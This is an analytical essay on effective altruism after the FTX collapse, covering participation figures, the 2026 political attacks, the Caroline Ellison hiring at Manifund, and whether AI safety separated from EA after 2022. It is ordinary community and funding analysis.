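CEA describes the falls of 2023 and 2024 only as moderate, so its 2025 growth could mean either a full recovery or a partial one. If participation fell by the same share *d* in both years and then grew by 25%, its size relative to 2022 would be:

(1 − *d*)² × 1.25

A fall of 10% a year gives 1.01, slightly above the 2022 level, while a fall of 15% a year gives 0.90. The Forum user Vasco Grilo made a similar point in response to the results and asked CEA to publish its tiers for earlier years.

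The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers in early 2026, above its previous peak of roughly 60,000 around the time FTX collapsed, though CEA points out that many subscribers never open it.

Conference attendance is harder to compare because the 2022 totals, 4,102 for EA Global and 5,623 for EAGx, include repeat attendance. To match them, EA Global attendees in 2025 would have needed to go to an average of 1.4 of its conferences each, and EAGx attendees 1.7. That is possible for EA Global but unlikely for EAGx, because each EAGx conference mainly serves one country or region. EAGx was therefore probably still smaller than in 2022. CEA held its largest single EA Global in 2025, and says it did so without making admission easier.

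Participation in CEA's online courses had probably not fully recovered. In 2022, 1,402 people attended at least one session of its introductory course. In 2025, 769 people finished at least one of its online courses, which would be an increase only if fewer than 55% of the 2022 participants had finished.

In 2025, attendees at EA Global and EAGx conferences made 151 full Giving What We Can pledges and 205 trial pledges. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, so the total was equivalent to 171.5 full pledges, up 76% from 97.7 in 2024. At the New York conference, 8% of attendees made some kind of pledge. But the movement as a whole gained over 1,400 pledges in 2022, about nine times the number of full pledges made at the 2025 conferences.

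### The attacks of autumn 2026

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on Twitter in mid-September 2026. Nolan and Forlini reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called EA's ideology "dangerous".

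Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused Pentagon demands to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth probably had this refusal in mind. The wider dispute was about regulation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned loudly about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. The administration feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies. Nolan and Forlini think attacking EA was a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to laws.

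David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called groups tied to EA part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to eNCA. The *New York Post* called EA a "wacky cult", and the White House accused EA in a memo of putting shrimp before families, a reference to its work on animal welfare.

Some critics treated EA as an organised force behind public alarm about AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) discussed Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction and whose announcement reached more than 100 million people in a day. Goertzel argued that Coxon had been worried about AI long before joining the industry and that an EA network had helped publicise his exit, though he accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. Help with publicity would not make a warning false, but readers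 might fairly want to know about it.

### How political stigma differs from scandal

After FTX, effective altruists could condemn the fraud and keep their beliefs, because fraud was never one of EA's principles. They cannot respond to the administration in the same way, because its officials object to the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and to the laws based on it. Members who hold that belief can defend it, hide it or give it up.

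Changing a name also helps less than it did. An AI safety group that stopped mentioning EA after 2022 could reasonably hope to avoid being associated with Bankman-Fried, but in 2026 it can still be attacked for saying publicly that AI might kill everyone. Attacks on AI safety can also damage the rest of EA, so that a charity distributing bed nets has to explain that it does not work on AI.

Political attacks also divide audiences more than fraud does, because almost everyone disapproves of stealing customers' deposits, while many Americans share the concern about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of respondents thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They suggest that such worries grew after the attacks began, but the companies were issuing their own warnings at the same time, so the attacks may not have caused the rise.

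About 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey leaned left. Criticism from a Republican administration may therefore lead few members to leave EA and could even make others more loyal. Such criticism is a greater risk for groups that need to persuade Republican officials about AI.

### CEA's decision to answer publicly

In late 2022 lawyers and legal proceedings kept many EA leaders quiet. In 2026, by contrast, Robinson told AFP that the attention was a chance to open up rather than retreat, because people had become curious about EA. He thought its ideas were strange enough that people could honestly misunderstand them, and that EA could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, was glad that EA had no leader or spokesperson, but admitted that this sometimes meant nobody told its story.

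Part of Robinson's answer was that EA should not be equated with AI safety. He said AI safety received the most emphasis, but that global health had received much more money for many years. The claim about money is weaker for recent spending. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Almost $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Adding the $310 million that GiveWell raised in a year from other donors brings global health to about $460 million. Funding for the two areas was close on these rough figures, though global health could still have received more over EA's history.

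Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who had joined EA by 2017, defended it at greater length in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026). She listed practical achievements, including an estimated 340,000 lives saved through GiveWell and early support for campaigns to build more housing. She described people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone as a loud minority, and suspected that some of them exaggerated their certainty to provoke action.

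Olvera's approach may reassure people who care about poverty, but it does not answer the administration's objection to regulating AI. It could also annoy members who think a catastrophe is likely. Showing that most members reject the highest risk estimates does not settle what governments should do, because someone who puts the risk at 10% might still want strict laws.

### Critics who want AI restrained

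Other critics think EA has done too little to stop AI companies. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Elmore had made a similar complaint about ties to the companies before the attacks, but Anthropic's stock market listing gave the criticism more force.

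On 18 November 2026, the day before Williams's essay appeared, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included safety researchers but also accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so not all of them supported restraint. Although the statement was about Anthropic and not EA, it matters to EA because many members work there and because a leading AI safety organisation was criticising a company that EA donors had helped to fund.

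Money is the most important part of this dispute. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company went public on 19 November, and Torres had predicted in September that the listing would bring EA billions of dollars. Gifts on that scale would worsen the existing conflict of interest. A charity could reduce the conflict by disclosing such gifts and finding other donors, but would find it hard to remove.

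Jacob Davis also argues in Jacobin that AI safety no longer meets EA's own tests for a good cause. He says that nobody has a sound plan for making AI safe, and that a field containing Anthropic, a company worth about $1.5 trillion, cannot be neglected. The second argument is weak, because Anthropic's value reflects what investors expect it to earn, not what anyone spends on safety. Davis makes a stronger point when he says that some safety research also makes AI more capable, a worry that many effective altruists share.

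The administration thinks EA wants too much control over AI, while Williams thinks EA is too compromised to demand as much control as is needed. Both can find examples, since some people in the movement fund campaigns to pause AI and others build it.

### Caroline Ellison and Manifund

Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy and went to prison. On 11 September 2026, Manifund, a small charity that helps donors fund projects, mostly in AI safety, announced that she had joined its staff. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) disclosed that she had started a work trial in July and become a full-time employee in August. She had worked with users and donors for two months under the name "Carol".

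Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, explained that he liked Ellison's writing, believed in redemption and felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, which had provided early funding for his previous company and paid for the retreat that drew him into EA. He also said she had already built a tool that found wrongly recorded transactions worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her.

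The first commenters were hostile. Cate Hall predicted that the hire would harm Manifund and other EA organisations. Another reader thought most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Toon reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (2026) that Chen himself had wondered whether the hire could "blow up quite badly".

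Robinson announced that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as a recruitment booth, at its events. He supported second chances but thought Ellison had moved far too quickly from prison to a position of influence over charitable money. He said a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA, whatever the effect on its reputation. He also objected that two people had made a decision that affected the whole community.

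Robinson's argument about earning trust is strong, and Ellison's use of a false name makes it stronger, because donors who dealt with her as "Carol" could not decide for themselves whether to trust her. Chen apologised for what he called a minor deception, but still endorsed it because people often use pseudonyms when their real names are famous. That defence is harder to accept in Ellison's case because she was famous for fraud.

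Austin Chen called CEA's response "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder. He pointed out that Manifund had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million in a year, a tiny part of EA. However, FTX had shown that one organisation's conduct can affect many others.

Manifund was also still in a legal dispute with the FTX bankruptcy estate. Chen said Manifund had received a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund, had already passed most of it on to charities, and had offered to return the rest. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) gives a larger sum, perhaps because FTX money had also gone to Chen's previous company. Chen considered making a large personal donation to help settle the case. By comparison, Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and returned about $1.7 million.

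The reaction shows that FTX could still anger effective altruists nearly four years later, but not that it divided them into two large camps. Chen and his critics agreed that the fraud was wrong and had damaged EA, but disagreed about how soon someone who took part in it should work in philanthropy again and who should decide. CEA could withhold a booth but had no authority over whom Manifund employed.

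Robinson apologised for CEA's handling of a document that disclosed that a colleague had been sexually assaulted, which an employee submitted to its human resources staff in autumn 2024. CEA did not investigate until the colleague complained in August 2025. Robinson accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes and had left the colleague to press the case herself. CEA's programmes grew in 2025, although most participants may not have known about the case at the time.

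### Early signs from 2026

CEA set a lower growth target of 10% to 15% at each tier for 2026 because it wanted to improve its programmes before expanding faster from 2027. A result in that range would therefore not show that the attacks had slowed EA's growth.

Robinson told AFP that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York in mid-October, but the article includes no attendance figure. A well-attended conference a month after the attacks began would suggest that they had not frightened committed members away, although some people had probably booked before September. It would be weak evidence about newcomers.

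FTX received fresh publicity after the conference. Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison, on 19 November, the day of Anthropic's flotation. *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* (Derschowitz, 2026) introduced Ellison's story to readers of the fashion magazine *Marie Claire*. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) linked the series to the flotation and argued that EA had taken its best ideas from development economists and then used them to excuse reckless ways of making money. CEA had expected the series since early 2026 and wanted to be ready for it. The number of new students and course applicants in early 2027 will show the series' effect better than attendance in October, because viewers who had never heard of EA may first learn of it through a story about fraud.

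## Did the scandals separate AI safety from effective altruism?

AI safety and EA moved apart after the FTX collapse, although Trump administration officials still attacked them as one movement in 2026. By then people could train for AI safety, find a job in it and attend its conferences without encountering EA, but EA's largest funder still paid for much of this. The scandals did not start the separation, because people inside EA had argued for it before November 2022. They may have sped it up, but their effect is hard to distinguish from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

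### Five measures of separation

Separation between AI safety and effective altruism (EA) is easier to measure in parts, because the two fields can use different names and still share donors. The parts include what organisations call themselves, how people enter the field, which events people attend, how they describe themselves and who pays them. The fields also need not separate completely. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* suggests that EA could relate to AI safety as it already relates to global health and animal welfare, where effective altruists are one group among many.

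Most AI safety organisations had no mention of effective altruism to remove from their names. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists more than 100 organisations, and none has "effective altruism" in its name. That includes the 39 technical groups that started before 2023, although any that have since changed their names would appear under the new ones.

EA's own institutions changed some names. Barnes (2023) noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy's "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team had become "GCR Capacity Building", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risks. The Longtermism Fund, which Giving What We Can had helped to run, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Both changes dropped "longtermism" but only the first dropped "EA", so they are partly evidence about the "longtermism" label rather than the "EA" label.

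*Routes into the field.* The best baseline is Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing or considering longtermist work. Respondents named up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Of the 867 answers, 45% to 50% clearly concerned EA or closely related communities. That is a high share, since people could also name a parent or their own temperament. But Open Philanthropy had chosen people it considered promising, and nobody has published a comparable survey since the collapse.

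Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in a memo in the summer of 2022 that she knew of relatively few people who had taken up full-time work on AI or pandemics because of the argument about existential risk alone. When she published the memo in 2023 as *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world*, she added that this had become less true.

The newer routes are now large. BlueDot Impact's alignment course made 342 offers in 2022, and the organisation has now trained over 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. MATS received about 2,200 applications for about 120 places in summer 2026. Its survey of 123 former trainees covered their jobs, funding, publications and which parts of the programme had helped them, but the results do not show how many had ties to EA.

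AI safety now has events and shared offices of its own. 80,000 Hours recommends The Curve conference, workshops by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the shared offices Constellation and LISA. But AI safety is still prominent at CEA's EA Global and EAGx conferences, which accounted for most of the credit that respondents gave CEA in the 2020 survey.

Self-description has the least data of these measures. In 2023 three CEA staff, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. The staff asked how people outside EA who do important AI safety work view EA. The answers were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral. Most respondents thought that engaging with EA improved people's safety work. But CEA was less likely to know experts who disagreed, and the questions were about other people, not how respondents described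 themselves.

A year later AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported results from about 375 people in two surveys, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists. Many people belonged to both groups. Neither survey shows whether fewer AI safety workers call themselves effective altruists than in 2022.

AI safety and effective altruism clearly still share funding. A Coefficient Giving employee explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that one team funds MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, The Curve and FAR.AI's events, as well as CEA and 80,000 Hours. An AI safety trainee who has never heard of EA may therefore depend on the same grantmakers as an EA conference.

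EA's leaders also still support AI safety. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees at a 2024 meeting of people who run EA's main organisations. On average, they wanted 26.8% of the movement's money to go to AI, more than to any other cause. Leaders surveyed in 2019 wanted a similar share.

### How AI safety grew after 2022

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time AI safety workers rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. The technical count misses many academics, and the non-technical count may be too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people included from the centre worked on relevant subjects.

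| Year started | Technical organisations | Policy, governance and advocacy organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

The rush to start technical organisations began before FTX failed. Policy organisations grew in number later, and some of the largest were new government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office had about 135 full-time AI safety staff between them, equal to about a fifth of the field's growth since 2022. Taxpayers fund these bodies, so AI safety funding has begun to separate from effective altruism at the edges of the field.

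Growth on this scale can reduce EA's share of the field even if nobody leaves EA. Suppose that half of the 400 workers in 2022 had come through EA, and that 30% of the 700 added by 2025 did so too:

(200 + 210) / 1,100 = 37%

EA's share falls from 50% to 37%, even though the number of people who came through EA more than doubles. The 50% and 30% are assumptions, since no one has measured either. But a researcher who compared a 2022 conference with one in 2025 could easily mistake newcomers arriving for people leaving EA.

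### What each cause would lead us to expect

| Possible cause | When separation should speed up | Who should move first | Reasons they should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA scandals | From November 2022, with a jump after each scandal | Groups that need the trust of governments | EA's reputation, or distrust of its leaders |
| ChatGPT and later AI progress | From December 2022, with each major advance | Newcomers who never had a tie to EA | The urgency of AI |
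| Loss of FTX money | Late 2022 and 2023 | Groups that relied on FTX grants | Budgets and legal risk |
| OpenAI board crisis | After 17 November 2023 | People who work in or with AI companies | EA's image in the technology industry |
| Need for allies in both parties | As governments began to consider AI laws, from 2023 | Policy and campaign groups | A broader coalition |
| Ordinary specialisation | Gradually, starting before 2022 | Technical researchers | Expertise and a clearer purpose |
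| Political attacks | During fights over AI laws in 2024, and again from September 2026 | Groups that lobby Republicans | Avoiding a partisan label |

These causes can work together. A policy group might want Republican allies because ChatGPT had put AI on the political agenda, and then find the EA name awkward because of FTX. The predictions can still help rule out some causes as the origin of the change.

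### Timing

The argument for recruiting people to AI safety without EA philosophy predates the collapse. In February 2022, *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (Nanda, 2022) argued that most moral views would justify working on AI and biological risks if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a person's lifetime, and biological risks at least 0.1%. On this view, introductory courses did not need to discuss future generations.

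Zabel's memo also cited visible progress in AI, the growing number of credible people worried about it, and the pandemic, which had made biological threats easier to imagine and shown that respected institutions could fail. Both documents support the view that specialisation and AI progress helped cause the separation.

The field's growth also followed an earlier trend to a large extent. A forecast from 2022, based on past growth, put the number of technical staff in 2025 at 484. The later count was 604. Starting from 300, the forecast therefore accounts for about 60% of the increase:

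(484 − 300) / (604 − 300) = 61%

This figure is a rough guide because the author changed how they counted organisations. It suggests that technical AI safety would have outgrown its EA origins fairly soon even without ChatGPT or FTX, though both may have added to its growth.

Many changes of name and strategy nevertheless came in 2023 or later. The scandals or ChatGPT could explain this timing, and annual figures cannot separate their effects because FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release were only 19 days apart. Monthly figures would hardly help, because an organisation that decided to rename itself in early December 2022 could have been reacting to either event and would have taken months to announce the new name.

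The loss of FTX money had a less clear effect. The number of new technical organisations fell from 14 in 2022 to 10 in 2023 and then rose to 15. A temporary shortage of grants would produce this pattern, but numbers this small also vary by chance. The shortage may also have pushed AI safety closer to EA in one respect, because groups that had relied on the Future Fund had more reason to apply to Open Philanthropy after the fund closed.

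The attacks of 2026 came too late to explain the change in 2023, but criticism linking EA and AI safety began earlier. Within about a month of the bankruptcy, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru (2022) wrote in the *Wired* article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that EA was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru mentioned FTX but thought EA's influence on AI research had received too little attention. An AI safety group could therefore have wanted distance from EA because of EA's views on AI, even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

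### Who moved first, and why

In a 2023 survey by Justen and colleagues, most of the experts agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand. This was among the three statements that technical experts agreed with most, but not among the top three for governance experts. That is slight evidence that fear of scandal was not the main reason, because governance experts depend on the trust of officials and so should have felt that fear most strongly.

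Governance experts agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not interested in EA, and they agreed with this much more than technical experts did. This fits governance work's need for allies. Each group had only 11 people, and three people were in both, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result counts against the simple explanation that policy groups distanced themselves from EA because of its reputation while researchers stayed loyal.

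Members' reactions to FTX support the same conclusion. Longtermists were less concerned than other members, yet their field then moved furthest from effective altruism.

People gave different reasons for the move from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". Barnes guessed that concern for public relations explained almost all of it, and found it odd that EA had promoted "longtermism" so heavily and then abandoned it with little explanation. Zabel replied that she had drafted her memo in summer 2022, and that forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner had since made her favour the newer term more. A researcher at Giving What We Can said that donors may want to prevent catastrophes for the sake of people alive today. The charity had stopped handling communications for the Longtermism Fund so that it could evaluate the fund's grants more independently.

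Another participant, who did technical AI safety research, was not a longtermist and expected more non-longtermists to join. She thought the broader name described the people already doing the work. This is a good reply to Barnes, because a label that excludes some of a field's workers is inaccurate even if it is popular.

An organisation that wants to distance itself from a scandal has little reason to say so publicly, so public explanations probably understate the role of reputation. Zabel's account is more credible than most because the date of her draft supports it. But anonymous answers to Justen and colleagues show that some experts did worry about AI safety's association with EA. Two were happy with what EA's central organisations were doing, provided that they did not tie AI safety too closely to EA. Others mentioned EA's reputation for being cultish. That complaint may have come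 from FTX, but not from the OpenAI crisis, which happened after the survey.

People also gave reasons for separation that concerned the fields themselves. In the comments on *Update on cause area focus working group*, one reader, who had proposed separate AI safety institutions before FTX collapsed, called FTX a minor influence compared with the rise in interest in AI. The reader thought that newcomers should not have to get through talk of giving away 10% of their income and becoming vegan to find AI safety, and that EA suffered if discussions of AI crowded out everything else. Another reader replied that those EA principles had persuaded donors to fund AI safety in the first place.

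### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman the same month that a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, so many journalists wrote about the two together. Altman's dismissal could have hurt AI safety in a way that FTX did not, because critics could use it to argue that people who believe AI is dangerous should not be trusted with a company. The fraud at FTX had nothing to do with that belief. A researcher at an AI company might have wanted to avoid the EA name because of the dismissal, even without caring about FTX.

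The crisis cannot have started the separation, because the experts surveyed in 2023 answered before it happened, and most already wanted EA-branded organisations working on AI safety to drop the brand. Effective altruists did not give the crisis much weight soon afterwards, and in the follow-up survey far fewer of them cited it than cited FTX.

Rethink Priorities repeated several questions from 2023 in its 2024 survey of EA leaders, so their views before and after the crisis can be compared. Leaders still strongly agreed that most AI outreach should avoid assuming an EA framework, and that the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups. The only detectable change was in agreement that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas, which fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

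The fall could reflect a change in who was invited. The survey was also too small to detect modest changes, and it covered people who run EA organisations, while the board crisis should have mattered most to engineers and executives. Nanda's impression that many people in Silicon Valley AI circles hold both FTX and the board crisis against EA is more relevant, but he could not say how much each contributed.

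### Political allies and the question of funding

Campaigners for AI laws need support well beyond EA. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how AI safety began with the idea that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem without attracting political attention. That approach could not work once campaigners had to persuade voters and legislators. The growth of policy organisations in 2023 and 2024 fits this explanation well, and so does PauseAI's stated wish to include people who do not share EA's beliefs.

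The fight over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, showed why a different name might not be enough to separate AI safety from EA. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, does not mention EA in its name, but anyone could look up the grants it had received. *The past and future of AI safety*, a hostile commentary, stressed that the centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and portrayed the bill as an EA project.

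Researchers faced the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some critics doubted the framing of a survey of AI researchers because the group behind it, AI Impacts, had taken money from EA Funds. Such criticism gives organisations a reason to seek other funders as well as another name. Much of the field still relies on Coefficient Giving, however, which suggests that political pressure was not the main cause of separation. Few other donors can make grants as large, which may explain why organisations have kept the funder and avoided the effective altruism label.

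### Global health and animal welfare as comparisons

Global health and animal charities faced the same EA scandals but had no equivalent of ChatGPT. If the scandals alone could separate a cause from EA, these causes should also have moved away after 2022, especially global health, whose supporters were more troubled by FTX than longtermists were.

The available figures show no break between global health and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy planned to give $300 million to GiveWell's recommended charities from 2023 to 2025, and the number of people donating through effective-giving organisations fell no faster in 2023 than in 2022. There is even less evidence on animal charities, because Animal Charity Evaluators' figures stop in 2022. None of these figures measure whether charity workers stopped calling themselves effective altruists.

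Global health was also already more separate from EA than AI safety was. Most people who distribute bed nets or campaign for farm animals had never belonged to EA. In both 2023 and 2024, EA's leaders were asked how strongly they agreed that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA, "like global health and animal welfare". In 2024 they agreed with this more strongly than with any other statement about AI. On this view, AI safety was growing beyond EA, as global health and animal welfare had done before any scandal.

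A researcher with good data on both could subtract one change from the other:

change in AI safety − change in global health = effect of the AI boom + (effect of scandals on AI safety − effect of scandals on global health)

The difference would measure the effect of the boom alone only if the scandals had affected both causes equally. They probably did not, because Bankman-Fried's foundation concentrated on longtermist causes. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that the scandals were sufficient, but it cannot show that they were unimportant in AI safety.

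### Would the two have separated without FTX?

Someone can accept that the idea of separating AI safety from EA came before the scandals and still consider the scandals decisive. Many good ideas in an organisation come to nothing, and in 2022 EA had momentum, money and a bestselling book. Zabel listed EA's appealing image as a reason to keep introducing people to AI risk through EA, since its work on poverty made a strange subject seem more respectable. She thought this advantage had shrunk considerably and might have disappeared. Without the FTX scandal, people alarmed by ChatGPT might naturally have turned to EA, and the boom in interest would then have enlarged EA instead of bringing recruits into AI safety by other routes.

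Some separations also have a documented link to the collapse of FTX. Effective Ventures decided to make BlueDot and its other projects independent partly because they shared legal risk after FTX, a risk that ChatGPT did not create. The decision may not have changed who funded the projects or what their staff thought of EA.

One argument is that FTX only sped up a separation that was already under way in early 2022. AI safety already had separate employers and courses, its technical workforce was growing quickly, and a senior EA funder was about to propose recruiting people without going through EA. Specialists would eventually have wanted their own institutions, because a single movement could not easily suit people with different needs. Zabel gave the example of people who wanted to discuss insect suffering freely and others who needed to appear respectable in Washington.

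This second account fits more of the evidence, because it explains why the arguments came before the scandals and why technical researchers were as ready as policy experts to drop the EA brand. But merely speeding up a change can still have a large effect. If FTX made the change happen five years earlier than it otherwise would have, it altered the careers of nearly everyone who entered the field in that time.

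Some people left EA because it had moved too close to AI safety, which also makes FTX's role look smaller. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one person complained that EA had gone "from tuberculosis to transhumanism" and said that this had nothing to do with FTX. Such departures leave EA more focused on AI, but AI safety is becoming less focused on EA as it grows, and both changes could have happened without a scandal.

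### A separation mainly of name

A third view is that very little has changed except the labels. BlueDot's account of its origins describes "a handful of us at Cambridge" who started reading groups. The two people who ran its alignment course in 2022 worked at EA Cambridge, which the account does not mention. The funders are much the same, and many senior people entered the field through EA. *The soul of EA is in trouble* claims that community builders had long counted AI careers as their main success.

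This view is right about much of the money, but it gives too little weight to newcomers. A student who joins AI safety because of a new model, or a civil servant the British government hires to test one, may never have held EA's beliefs. As these people gain senior posts, they can change what the field works on, even if the same funder pays for its training. Some AI safety workers also do not accept longtermism, so the field differs from EA in more than name.

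Whether name or substance matters more depends on the question. Someone investigating conflicts of interest should look at the grants that still connect EA and AI safety. Someone predicting whether the next EA scandal will damage AI safety should also consider how many AI safety workers feel that an attack on EA is an attack on them. Their share of the field has probably fallen, but their number may have risen.

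### Data that could separate the causes

The evidence rules out the OpenAI crisis and the attacks of 2026 as the origin of the separation, and it makes the FTX collapse an unlikely origin. The separation sped up in 2023, but the evidence does not show how much of that was due to FTX and how much to ChatGPT, because almost everyone in AI safety experienced both at nearly the same time and no survey asked the same workers about their ties to EA before and after.

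Training programmes may already hold the missing records. BlueDot's 2022 course drew 450 applications and asked for a CV and career plans, and MATS has run since 2021. Researchers could count how many applicants each year mentioned an EA group, conference or pledge, and check whether that number fell or only became a smaller share of a larger total. A fall among people who had taken part in EA before November 2022 would suggest that the scandals were the cause, while a stable number of EA applicants alongside a rising number of others would suggest that ChatGPT was.

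Applicants who hid their EA connections would distort the count, since a CV that doesn't mention EA can mean that the applicant has no ties to it or is embarrassed by them. Comparing applications with old conference lists would help, if participants agreed. MATS could also ask future applicants how they first heard of AI safety and whether they call themselves effective altruists, which would distinguish people who avoid the name from people who never had a reason to use it.
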